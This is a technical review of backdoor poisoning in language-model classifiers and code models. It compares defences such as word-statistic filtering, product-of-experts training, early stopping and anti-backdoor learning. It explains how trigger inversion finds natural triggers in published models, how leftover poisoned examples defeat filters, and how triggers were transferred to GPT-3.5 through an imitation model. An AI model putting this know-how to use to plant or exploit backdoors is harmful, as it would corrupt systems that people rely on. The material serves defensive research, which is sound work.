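In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu and colleagues compared defences with BERT classifiers trained on clean data. Those classifiers still gave the target label to some texts with triggers.

| ASR of the clean model | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Syntactic | Error rate on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11.2% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| Offensive tweets | 7.1% | 6.1% | 5.3% | 16.5% |
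| AG News | 0.7% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 5.5% |

Much of this is ordinary error. If the classifier's mistakes on SST-2 fall evenly on both classes, it mislabels about 9% of negative sentences as positive without any trigger, and the rare words add only about two percentage points. On the other datasets, the general error rate is a rougher estimate of ordinary error's contribution, because the ASR includes only mistakes that produce the attacker's chosen label. AG News has four categories, so most mistakes there produce a different label.

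The inserted sentence raises the rate on SST-2 by about 13 points, and the syntactic trigger raises it by about 16. Some of the syntactic increase may come from paraphrases that changed the sentiment, but this is less likely to explain the effect of an inserted sentence that expresses no opinion. SST-2 texts are short, so a neutral extra sentence can make up a large part of the input, and it seems to change some predictions from negative to positive.

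*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* proposes a correction, the attack success rate difference (ASRD). It compares a poisoned model with a clean one on the same triggered texts:

ASRD = | ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model |

For BERT on SST-2, the correction makes little difference to rare words and a great deal of difference to styles.

| Trigger | Clean model | Poisoned model | ASRD |
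|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Syntactic | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Biblical style | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Poetic style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 |
| Song lyrics | 85.3% | 91.5% | 6.2 |

On a dataset of hate speech, poisoning barely raised the success rate of the song-lyrics style, from 90.8% to 90.9%. An attacker could therefore succeed almost as often by restyling the text without a backdoor.

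The clean model may have failed because the restyled sentences are unlike anything in its training data, which a perplexity test suggested for 21% of the poetic ones. Alternatively, restyling may have changed the sentiment. The paper gives examples of this but does not estimate how common it is, so it is unclear from these figures how many of the 80% are real mistakes.

A model that misjudges a sentence after a change of style is relying on surface cues, but ASRD subtracts these real mistakes. So although ASRD is a good measure of whether a backdoor is gone, it doesn't reliably show whether the model has stopped relying on style. The same paper proposes a defence called Trigger Breaker, which lowers the ASRD for poetic style from 13.9 to 1.9, a close to perfect result for backdoor removal. Yet if the clean model's 79.5% is still the baseline, the defended model gives the attacker's label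 to between 78% and 81% of poetic sentences.

One defence did better than the clean model. In the best variants of their method, Liu and colleagues measured ASRs on SST-2 of 6.1% for rare words, 12.6% for the inserted sentence and 14.7% for the syntactic trigger, all well below the rates for the clean model. They conclude that the defended model also resists "semantic shortcuts" that come with inserting a trigger. That is possible, but the model may instead have overcorrected, learning from the poisoned data to lean away from the target label when it meets those particular triggers. Tests with cues that nobody planted would distinguish the two. (ASRD would be misleading in this case, because it takes the absolute value and would count an improvement of five points as five points of attack strength.)

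### Searching a clean model for triggers

Triggers designed for a poisoned model are a weak test of a clean one, because an attacker would look for the words that affect the clean model most. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such triggers in 14 text classifiers that others had trained and published. They call a successful trigger in such a model a natural backdoor. The trigger has to be a fixed change that works on most inputs, and a human reader should still give the altered text its original label.

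They found the triggers by a method called trigger inversion, which defenders also use to recover planted ones. The tester picks a target label and a small set of clean texts, adds a few placeholder words at a fixed position, and looks for the words *t* that minimise

average over texts *x* of L( f(x ⊕ t), target )

where x ⊕ t is the text with the words added, *f* is the classifier, and L is its error measured against the target label. A low value means that the words make the classifier choose the target for nearly all the texts.

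Trying every combination of words would take far too long, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words gives about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible four-word triggers. Gradient descent is the usual shortcut, but it improves a guess in many tiny steps, and no word is a tiny step away from "film". Trigger inversion therefore fills each placeholder with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, represented by the weighted average of their vectors. The blend might begin as 40% "film", 30% "table" and 30% "refreshing". Gradient descent then gradually raises the shares of the words that move the classifier towards the target. The method also pushes the blend towards a single word, so it might end as 1% "film", 1% "table" and 98% "refreshing". The tester then inserts that word and measures the ASR on the full test set.

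On the sentiment datasets, Tao and colleagues needed only 40 sample reviews for the search. On Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film-review sentences, four words were enough for an ASR above 94% on classifiers built from BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On AG News, triggers of two to six words achieved an ASR above 90%. A single word succeeded in 85% of cases against one classifier trained on the long IMDB reviews. Ordinary error can explain only a small part of these success rates. In one of their examples, adding the word "tomatoes" turned about 90% of verdicts from positive to negative. Rotten Tomatoes is also the name of a website that collects film reviews, so the classifier may have learned the association from there.

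Another of their triggers is "compelling refreshing refreshing", which makes the classifier label negative reviews as positive. These are words of praise, so they are legitimate evidence of a positive review, and the classifier can fail without giving them an abnormal weight. Suppose each word is ten times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the toy classifier that adds up word weights, the correct weight for each is then ln 10, or about 2.3. Three such words add 6.9 to the score, which moves a typical negative review from −4 to +2.9 and gives it a 95% probability of being positive. The mistake is to count three stray words at the start of a review as three independent pieces of evidence, when a person would probably ignore them.

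The definition depends partly on how a reader would judge the altered text, but Tao and colleagues had no practical way to calculate this for thousands of reviews, so they used the number of added words instead. One or two neutral words almost certainly don't change a review's meaning. One of their two search methods always inserts ten words, which could change the opinion in a short sentence, so the results for short triggers are more convincing.

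### Renaming a variable in computer code

Computer code avoids most of this difficulty. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, so a classifier that looks for security flaws should give the same output. *Securing Code Understanding* used trigger inversion to look for variable and function names that change a model's output. It counts an attack as successful only if the model did not already give the target output before the renaming, so the attack success rate excludes ordinary errors.

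In flaw detection, the ASR of natural triggers ranged from 3% to 74%, depending on the model and the target label. For example, renaming a variable to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made one model classify flawed code as safe. Planted triggers reached almost 100% on the same task. The undefended flaw detectors were only 60% to 66% accurate, so many of their predictions may have been borderline and easy to change with a small edit to the input. In code summarisation and repair, natural triggers produced a chosen wrong word in 1% to 22% of cases.

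Larger models were also vulnerable. StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, in versions with just over a billion parameters, had ASRs of 3% to 10% on summaries. To attack GPT-3.5, whose parameters are not public, the researchers trained a small model to imitate it and searched the imitation for triggers. One trigger worked on GPT-3.5 in 12% of cases, while two others failed. None of these models is close to the leading ones of 2026, so the figures are little guide to how vulnerable today's best models are.

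The paper traces the triggers to the training data. A word counted as biased if the share of its occurrences that went with the target output was more than three standard deviations above the average for all words. Every trigger examined for code search and summarisation contained at least one biased word, and removing that word weakened the trigger far more than removing any other. In code search, the name "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" raised a piece of code to 31% of the way down the list of results for queries about files. Without "filename", the code dropped to 41%.

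The five most biased words together worked only slightly better as a trigger than five random words, and far worse than the triggers found by the search. Knowing the correlations in a dataset is therefore not enough to attack a model trained on it. Some of the biased words are also hardly spurious, since code that contains "filename" often handles files, and a programmer searching for such code would look for that word.

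The defence experiment comes closest to answering this section's question. It applied five defences to unpoisoned flaw detectors, then tested the detectors with the natural triggers already found. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over both target labels.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Discard training examples with unusual internal vectors (AC) | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
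| Discard training examples with words that disrupt the code (KillBadCode) | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| Limit how closely the model fits the training labels (DeCE) | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| Clean suspicious names from the input (CodePurify) | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Retrain against the triggers found (unlearning) | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Cleaning the input more than halved the success rate on the two vulnerable models, so trigger removal can also weaken natural triggers. "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" is an odd variable name, just as "cf" is an odd word, so a filter for odd names has a good chance of catching it. The filter would probably be less effective against a plain name such as "filename". The two methods that discard training data had mixed results, and limiting the fit made one model worse by nine points.

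Unlearning trains the model on examples that contain the known triggers but contradict the target label, much as an antidote does for a planted trigger. It nearly eliminated the triggers' effect on the two vulnerable models, but the researchers warn that a trigger the search missed may work almost as well as before. The same caveat applies to the other defences, because the researchers tested every defended model with triggers found on the undefended one, whereas a real attacker could search the defended model for new ones.

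Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in image models. For one kind of natural trigger, STRIP, which rejects inputs whose predictions are too stable, missed fewer than 20% of attacks in only three of 20 models. Natural triggers are harder to detect because they consist of features the model also uses on ordinary inputs.

### Why clean data teaches shortcuts

Natural triggers are an extreme case of the shortcuts that researchers had found text classifiers using years earlier. Much of that work used natural language inference, the three-way labelling of sentence pairs that MNLI also tests. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier that received only the second sentence of each pair. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing, which gives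 about 33%. It labelled about 67% of pairs correctly in one standard dataset and 53% in another, because the crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences had left clues in their wording, such as "no" or "never" in sentences meant to contradict the first. A model can also use the words that two sentences share, which helps to explain why RoBERTa-large did so much worse on pairs designed to make that cue misleading.

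*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives several reasons why models prefer surface cues to the intended evidence. A cue may be easier to learn or less noisy. Large models can also memorise the exceptions to a shortcut instead of learning a better rule.

Noise can lead a classifier to rely on a shortcut. Suppose the words expressing an opinion point to the right label in 85% of reviews, since some reviewers are sarcastic or use unusual vocabulary, while the choice between "film" and "movie" happens to point to the right label in 90%. If the two signals are independent given the label, the toy classifier's best weights are ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, for the opinion and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for the cue, so it follows the cue whenever the two disagree.

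This classifier has a clean accuracy of 90% because it correctly labels every review where the cue points to the right label and mislabels the other 10%. If an attacker adds 100 reviews containing "cf" and a perfect defence finds and deletes all of them, the weights return to 1.73 and 2.20. The attack success rate falls to that of a clean model, but clean accuracy is still 90%, and "film" or "movie" still determines the prediction when it contradicts the reviewer's opinion.

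### Does fixing one cue fix the others?

Counterfactual augmentation is the best-known attempt to correct shortcuts by changing the training data. A person edits each text just enough to reverse its true label and adds the edited version to the dataset. For example, "a dull film" becomes "a gripping film" and is labelled positive.

In principle, this can neutralise cues that nobody has identified. Suppose "film" appears in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. If the editors leave the word alone, it appears in 10% of the edited positive reviews and 90% of the edited negative ones. Across the originals and edits together, "film" appears in half of the reviews with each label, so its best weight is zero. The same should apply to a trigger in a clean-label attack. An editor who turns a positive review containing "cf" into a negative one, without touching "cf", unknowingly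 adds an example that counteracts the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the editor would probably notice the wrong label before making the edit.

For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) hired crowdworkers to edit film reviews and inference pairs so that the correct label changed, while avoiding unnecessary changes to the text. Classifiers trained only on the originals did badly on the edited versions, and classifiers trained only on the edited versions did badly on the originals. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

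The benefit does not reliably extend to texts from other sources. Joshi and He (2022) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Editors change only some of the words that matter, and the model learns to rely on those. It learns to ignore real evidence that the editors left in place, just as it ignores "film". For example, if a reviewer wrote "I checked my watch twice" and the editor changes only "dull" to "gripping", the training data will contain a positive review in which someone checked their watch, and the model learns to disregard a fairly good sign of boredom.

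Joshi and He also found that the edits can strengthen spurious correlations already in the data. For example, suppose "not" appears in 30% of the negative reviews and 20% of the positive ones, and editors make the positive reviews negative, inserting "not" in half of those that lack it. The word then appears in 60% of the new negative reviews (the 20% that already had it plus half of the other 80%). It now predicts a negative review more strongly than before, so the model may rely on it more, even in phrases like "not a dull moment".

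Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of side effect in image recognition, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Their datasets contained several shortcuts at once, such as the background and an object that often appeared beside the one to be recognised. Methods that reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut often increased its reliance on another.

Overlapping cues would produce this effect. Suppose that every review with "film" also ends with the critic's initials. Either cue predicts the label equally well, so training might give each a weight of 1.1. If a developer removes "film" from the data, training would give the initials the full 2.2. The classifier would depend on irrelevant cues as much as before, but a test that swaps "film" for "movie" would wrongly indicate that the problem is gone.

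Backdoor defences could have the same side effect. If a program deletes "cf" from the training data but keeps the false labels, 100 negative reviews are still marked positive, and the model has to fit those labels using the remaining words. Any words those reviews share would gain weight. The effect is probably small at a poisoning rate of 1%, but it could matter at the 20% that researchers often use for syntactic triggers. This prediction rests only on arithmetic, and the experiment on code models cannot test it because its training data had no false labels from an attacker.

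Tao and colleagues observed that protection against one kind of natural trigger carries over only partly to others. They retrained an image model on pictures with artificial patches, which cut the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two points. The success rate of a trigger that changed the whole picture's style fell only from 90% to 73%. A trigger that covered half of the picture with another image succeeded every time, before and after retraining.

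### How much does the remaining weakness matter?

There are good arguments that a defence only needs to take away the attacker's control. Someone who attacks a clean model must accept whatever trigger the search finds, which may be a string that a filter or a moderator would notice. The search also requires the model's parameters or a good imitation of the model. It took about a quarter of an hour for detecting flaws in code and up to about five hours for summaries, and in both tasks the triggers it found were much less reliable than planted ones.

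The results for text classifiers weaken this argument. An attacker can download a published sentiment classifier, run the search once with 40 sample reviews, and reuse the same few words on every text. Such a trigger works more than 90% of the time, so it is nearly as useful as a planted one, and the attacker doesn't need access to the training data. Removing a planted backdoor therefore helps a defender a lot with the code summarisers, where natural triggers rarely work, but much less with a public classifier that four ordinary words can defeat.

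Removing surface cues can also lower accuracy. The toy classifier that relies on "film" and "movie" is right on 90% of reviews from its training sources, while one that uses only opinion words is right on 85%.

| | Follows the cue | Uses only opinion words |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews from the same sources | 90% | 85% |
| Reviews where the cue is no guide | 50% | 85% |

A company that will only classify reviews from the same magazine and forum has a reason to keep the shortcut. The shortcut becomes a serious fault when the reviews come from somewhere else, or when a writer learns that saying "film" helps. Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of telling water birds from land birds in photographs. The background is misleading if the aim is to recognise the bird, but it is the right evidence if the aim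 is to identify the habitat. To remove every cue of this kind, the designers of a defence would have to know what the model is for.

### The same model before and after a defence

None of these studies directly measures how a backdoor defence affects a poisoned model's other shortcuts. The studies of text defences described so far report ASR and clean accuracy, which can both be perfect while the model still relies on "film" as much as before. The experiment on code models tested natural triggers before and after a defence, but those models had no planted backdoor to remove.

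The missing experiment would combine the two. A tester would poison a dataset that also contains a known natural cue, train one classifier on it, and train a second on the same data without the poison. Before and after applying a defence, the tester would measure how much each model relies on "film" and "movie" in reviews without the trigger. The tester would then run a new trigger search on each model, with the same time limit, to see whether natural triggers had become harder to find. The training would also have to be repeated several times without any defence, because two runs on the same data can differ by a few points.

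The defences should give different results. ONION leaves the classifier's weights alone, so the verdicts should change as often as before unless the filter happens to delete the cue. Paraphrasing the training data might weaken the cue if the paraphraser often swaps "film" for "movie", but would otherwise leave it intact. NCL's contrastive training has the best chance of a wider effect because it is not specific to triggers. If the defended model relied on "film" less than its clean twin does, the defence would have done more than remove the backdoor.

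## Do methods against spurious correlations remove backdoors?

A backdoor is a spurious correlation planted by an attacker, and defenders have adapted some of the methods researchers already had for weakening natural ones. Some defences delete training examples whose words predict the label suspiciously well. Others train a weak model to learn the easiest cues so that the main model learns the rest. Related defences limit how closely a model fits its data, or find poisoned examples by how quickly the model learns them. Because all of these methods target strong correlations instead of odd text, they could in principle also weaken cues that nobody planted.

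### Deleting examples whose words predict the label too well

In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) score every word in the training data by how unevenly it is spread over the labels. For a word *a* and a label *y*, the score is

z = ( p̂(y|a) − p(y) ) / √( p(y) · (1 − p(y)) / n )

Here *n* is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂(y|a) is the share of those examples with the label *y*, and p(y) is the label's share of the whole dataset. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap between these two shares that chance alone would produce. A score of 10 means the observed gap is ten times that size.

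Suppose half of the reviews in a dataset are positive. If the trigger "cf" appears in 100 reviews, all labelled positive, its score is 0.5/√(0.25/100), or 10. If the ordinary word "dull" appears in 400 reviews, 90% of them negative, its score is 0.4/√(0.25/400), or 16. "Dull" scores higher despite its weaker link to a label because the score also grows with the number of examples. A cut-off low enough to flag "cf" would therefore also flag "dull".

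He and colleagues score sentence structure in the same way. A program parses each sentence into a tree, and the features are the paths from the top of the tree to each word's part of speech. One path runs from a noun phrase through an adjective phrase to an adverb. A syntactic trigger, such as an opening "when" clause, produces paths that are rare in ordinary sentences and occur mostly with the target label.

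The filter marks a feature as suspicious if its score lies about 18 standard deviations or more from the average for all features in the dataset. It deletes the training examples that contain a suspicious feature, and the developer trains on the rest. The method needs no trusted data and no trained model, so it takes few resources to run. He and colleagues chose the cut-off after preliminary experiments on data they had poisoned themselves, so it may not suit every dataset.

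They tested the filter with BERT on SST-2, the offensive tweets, AG News and QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. They poisoned 20% of the training examples. The word filter caught every example with a rare-word or inserted-sentence trigger on all four datasets. For the syntactic trigger, the table gives the share of poisoned examples that each version missed.

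| | SST-2 | Tweets | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 1.2% | 1.2% | 25.9% | 0.5% |
| Tree filter | 0.5% | 3.9% | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Tree filter, then word filter | 0.5% | 1.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |

The filter for single words finds many syntactic triggers even though these contain no fixed words, probably because the paraphrasing program overuses words such as "when" and "if". The filter can also catch triggers that don't look odd. When He and colleagues used common words as triggers, it lowered the ASR from about 99% to 9% on SST-2 and 5% on QNLI. ONION would have more trouble with such triggers because it looks for words that don't fit.

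The combined version of the filter discarded between 4% and 38% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and the attack. The word filter alone discarded 25% of the clean sentences in SST-2, where the trigger was "I watched this movie", but at most 6% on the other datasets, where the trigger was "no cross, no crown". The figure for SST-2 is probably higher because many clean film reviews contain words like "this" and "movie". Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on average, so these datasets seem to contain more examples than BERT needs.

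### How many missed examples are enough?

After the combined filter was applied, rare-word and inserted-sentence triggers succeeded at rates within 1.4 points of those for a model trained on clean data, so this test showed no remaining backdoor. The syntactic trigger was harder to remove. On AG News it still succeeded 99.5% of the time, although the filter had found almost 93% of the poisoned examples.

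The attack still works because the filter leaves too many poisoned examples behind. The attacker poisoned 21,600 of the 108,000 training examples in AG News, and a filter that misses 7.2% of those leaves about 1,550. That is roughly 2% of the filtered dataset, which is enough to create a backdoor. A clustering method that He and colleagues used for comparison had the same problem. It found 97.5% of the inserted-sentence poison in SST-2, but the attack still succeeded every time.

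Tests on QNLI at several poisoning rates show the effect of smaller remainders. These used the word filter against the syntactic trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | Missed by the filter | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | about 4 | 87.1% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 5,000 | about 35 | 96.1% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10,000 | about 50 | 98.0% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 20,000 | about 100 | 99.1% | 19.6% |

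The attack success rate rises with the number of missed examples, from close to the clean model's 3.9% to about five times that. A similar number of missed examples can also do much more harm to one model than to another. When the combined filter cleaned the QNLI training data, about 100 poisoned examples remained for each model. The smaller RoBERTa model then gave the attacker's label 60% of the time and the larger one 52%, compared with 19% for BERT.

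Lower poisoning rates also weaken the statistic itself. If half of the examples have the target label and every example with the trigger has it, the formula simplifies to z = √n. The table applies this to a trigger in SST-2, which has 67,349 training examples. (It ignores the fact that heavy poisoning makes the target label itself more common, which lowers the score.)

| Poisoning rate | Examples with the trigger | Score |
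|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13,470 | 116 |
| 5% | 3,367 | 58 |
| 1% | 673 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 67 | 8 |

An ordinary word like "dull" scores 16 whatever the poisoning rate, so a trigger that scores far above the rest of the vocabulary at a 20% poisoning rate falls below ordinary opinion words at 0.1%. The lowest rate He et al. tested was 1%, at which the word filter missed 17% of the syntactic poison in SST-2 and left an attack success rate of 38%.

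An attacker needs far less than 20%. Gupta and Krishna's dirty-label attack succeeded every time with fewer than 300 examples out of about 60,000, and a trigger seen 300 times would score only about 17. Their clean-label attack needed close to 3,000 examples, for a score of about 55. Clean-label attacks are harder for a person to notice but should be easier for this filter to catch, because the score depends only on how the trigger and the label occur together, not on whether the label is true.

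The filter can only score features that someone has thought to count. He et al. did not test a style trigger, and they expect defenders to need new features as attackers find new triggers. They also assume that the developer starts from a clean pre-trained model, since filtering the fine-tuning data can't remove a backdoor that is already in the weights.

### Absorbing the backdoor in a weaker model

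A defender can instead keep all the data and change what the model learns from it. *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, by Liu and colleagues, proposes one such defence, DPoE (denoised product of experts). Geoffrey Hinton introduced products of experts in 2002 to combine several models, and other researchers later used them to keep classifiers from learning natural shortcuts.

DPoE trains two models side by side. The main model is a complete BERT, and the "trigger-only" model consists of just the first few layers of one. A few layers are enough to link "cf" to a label, but they are worse at working out what a review means. For each text, the main model gives the labels the probabilities *p*, the trigger-only model gives them the probabilities *b*, and the combined prediction is

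p̂ = softmax( log p + β · log b )

The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. With β = 1, this is the same as multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling. A larger β gives the trigger-only model more influence. Training adjusts both models to minimise the error of the combined prediction. The developer then discards the trigger-only model and uses the main model.

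For example, a poisoned review containing "cf" has the label "positive". The trigger-only model has already learned the trigger and gives *b* = (0.98, 0.02) for positive and negative, while the main model gives *p* = (0.5, 0.5). The products, 0.49 and 0.01, rescale to a combined prediction of (0.98, 0.02). The size of the gradient on the main model's score for "positive" is the gap between the label, 1, and the combined probability, which is 0.02. Without the trigger-only model, it would be 0.5, or 25 times as large. If both models give (0.5, 0.5) for a clean review, the combined prediction equals the main model's own, and the gradient stays at 0.5.

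The same calculation shows how the method could weaken a natural cue. Suppose 90% of reviews with "film" are positive, and the shallow model has learned this, so *b* is (0.9, 0.1) whenever the word appears. While the main model gives both labels equal probability, each positive review with "film" pushes it towards "positive" with a force of 0.1, and each negative one pushes it the other way with a force of 0.9. There are nine positive reviews for every negative one, so the pushes on the weight of "film" cancel out and the main model does not learn to use the word. It still learns "dull", provided that the shallow model has not learned that word too.

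The balance depends on β. With β = 2, the two forces become about 0.012 and 0.988, so the negative reviews outweigh the positive ones and the main model learns to treat "film" as evidence against a positive verdict. A strong trigger-only model can therefore reverse a cue's effect instead of just removing it.

### What false labels add

Natural shortcuts come with true labels. A positive review that contains "film" really is positive, so it does no harm if the main model learns something from it. But a poisoned review's label contradicts its content, so even a push of 0.02 teaches the main model a little false information about "dull".

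Liu and colleagues therefore add one of four denoising techniques:

- R-Drop processes each text twice, with different random parts of the network switched off, and penalises the model if the two predictions differ.
- Label smoothing trains the model towards a softened label, such as 95% positive instead of 100%.
- Re-weighting gives less weight to examples about which the trigger-only model is very confident.
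- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second error term that treats the model's prediction as the truth and measures how far the given label departs from it.

The developer also has to choose settings such as β without any clean data or knowledge of the trigger. Liu and colleagues build a substitute test set from the poisoned data. An example probably contains the trigger if only the shallow model gives its label a high probability, and it is probably clean if only the main model does. Good settings give low accuracy on the first group, whose labels are mostly false, and high accuracy on the second.

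The table shows the ASR for BERT on SST-2, with clean accuracy in brackets. The attacks are the same as in the earlier comparison of input filters, and each succeeded more than 95% of the time without a defence.

| | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Syntactic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product of experts | 10.0% (90.6%) | 18.2% (90.8%) | 29.1% (89.5%) | 28.4% (89.7%) |
| DPoE, R-Drop | 6.1% (91.2%) | 12.6% (91.5%) | 23.0% (88.9%) | 12.7% (89.7%) |
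| DPoE, label smoothing | 10.0% (90.8%) | 23.9% (90.2%) | 18.0% (90.1%) | 19.0% (90.8%) |
| DPoE, re-weighting | 7.0% (91.6%) | 15.2% (90.0%) | 14.7% (89.3%) | 20.0% (90.4%) |
| DPoE, symmetric cross-entropy | 10.1% (91.3%) | 25.9% (91.3%) | 30.5% (89.1%) | 26.3% (90.8%) |

Most of the drop in ASR comes from the shallow model. Averaged over the four attacks, a plain product of experts lowers the ASR from 98% to 21%, and R-Drop lowers it further to 14%. Symmetric cross-entropy makes the average slightly worse. No technique gives the best results against every attack, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't pick the best one for each, so it is fairer to judge DPoE by one technique's results across all four attacks than by its best figures.

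Liu and colleagues introduced denoising mainly to protect clean accuracy. It raised the average by at most half a point on SST-2, but the gains were larger on the tweets and AG News. Under the rare-word attack, accuracy rose from 82% to between 84% and 85% on the tweets, and from 90% to between 93% and 95% on AG News.

DPoE also works in the case where the z-score filter failed, although the two sets of experiments are not identical. On AG News, it reduced the ASR of the syntactic trigger to between 0.05% and 15%, depending on the denoising technique. The clean model's ASR was 5%, well above the lowest of these figures, which was reached with an accuracy of 90%, compared with 94% for the clean model. On the tweets, DPoE with Llama-2-7B reached an ASR of exactly zero for two of the triggers and lost about three points of accuracy. An overcorrection like the one with β = 2 would explain both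 results, but it would mean that the main model still responds to a surface cue.

### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

Other defences use a single model and train it less. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, 2022) observed that a pre-trained model learns a poisoned dataset in two stages. It first learns the task, which most examples share, and later the trigger, which few contain. A developer who keeps the model in the first stage should get a good classifier without the backdoor.

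They tried three ways of doing this with RoBERTa. The first two were training for fewer epochs (passes through the data) and lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The third was reducing the model's capacity to change by freezing the pre-trained network and adding a small trainable module, with all of the module's parameters computed from a bottleneck of very few numbers. On SST-2 with a rare-word trigger, shrinking one module's bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 lowered the ASR from 97% to 8% and accuracy from 94.5% to 93.7%.

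An inserted sentence was harder to keep out.

| Inserted sentence, SST-2 | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 100% | 94.6% |
| Bottleneck of 4 | 98.4% | 94.0% |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 42.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 epochs | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 2 epochs | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| 1 epoch | 35.2% | 90.8% |

A bottleneck of 4 stops rare-word triggers but has almost no effect on an inserted sentence, so the right setting depends on the trigger. When Zhu and colleagues compared their approach with four older defences, they reported an attack success rate of about 42% for both the inserted sentence and biblical style, but they used the smallest bottleneck for the first and the lowest learning rate for the second. With the smallest bottleneck, biblical style succeeded 61% of the time. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which of these two settings to use.

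More poisoned data also makes the second stage start sooner. With the smallest bottleneck, the ASR of the syntactic trigger rose from 42% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 66% at 20%. On AG News, fewer epochs and lower learning rates did little against this trigger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases change news texts so much that the model learns the pattern easily.

Another drawback of training less is that it suppresses whatever is rare in the data, whether that is a trigger or a legitimate kind of text. They showed this without any attack. They mixed 6,920 film-review sentences with 464 news texts and trained one model on both tasks. Shrinking the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy on the reviews by about two points, but accuracy on the news fell from 95% to 71%.

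### Finding poison by how quickly the model learns it

Anti-backdoor learning, a defence for image classifiers, relies on the opposite observation, that models learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks. The training error always fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, because a patch that always appears with one label is easier to learn than the appearance of a dog. For six of the attacks, the error on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, since a trigger that a model learned slowly would need more poisoned images or work less well.

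Picking out the images with the lowest error doesn't work reliably by itself, because the network soon fits many clean images too. The defence therefore widens the gap. For the first 20 epochs it minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the error on an image and γ is a threshold of 0.5. While the error is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the error drops below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. With the usual error measure, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61%. Most clean images hover around that level, but the network learns poisoned ones so quickly that their error falls below the threshold anyway.

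After 20 epochs, the defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest error. For the remaining 80 epochs, the network minimises the error on the other 99% minus the error on that 1%, so it learns to get the isolated images wrong. At a poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, and the defender isolates only 500 images. Training against those 500 also counteracts the remaining poisoned images, because nearly all the poisoned images link the same trigger to the same label. Deleting the 500 would have left about 4,500 poisoned images in the training set.

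Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98% to 8%. For the two clean-label attacks, it ended below 0.1%. The network's accuracy averaged 85%, compared with 89% for an ordinary network trained on clean images, so Li and colleagues are generous in describing the two as almost the same.

The method did worse when the trigger was another image blended faintly into the whole picture. That attack still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time on three datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that the blended pattern resembles patterns in ordinary photographs, which makes the poisoned images harder to isolate. If they are right, the method becomes less effective as planted triggers become more like natural cues.

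Li and colleagues did not test their defence on text. If a language model learns the trigger late, the examples with the lowest error after a few epochs would mostly be easy clean ones, and the defence would then train the model to get those wrong.

### Does a model learn the backdoor or the task first?

Zhu and colleagues point to a likely reason the two observations conflict. Li and colleagues trained their networks from random starting weights, so the networks had to learn what a dog looks like. A pre-trained model has already learned most of what an ordinary task requires, but nothing that links "cf" to a label. To check this, Zhu and colleagues took an image network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it on poisoned data with a low learning rate. In the first few epochs, it learned the task but mostly did not learn the patch trigger. The same approach failed against a blended trigger,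 so pre-training does not always make a model learn the task before the trigger.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence about networks that start from random weights. Its defence, Trapping and Removing, adds a small side branch of two or three layers that runs from the image straight to the classifier. Early in training, the branch responded to triggers more often than the main network did and was less accurate on clean images. Extra loss terms push the two networks' features and predictions apart, and the developer then discards the branch. The paper reports good results against ten attacks on images. *Setting the Trap* (2023) applies a similar idea to text, using the lower layers of a pre-trained language model as the trap.

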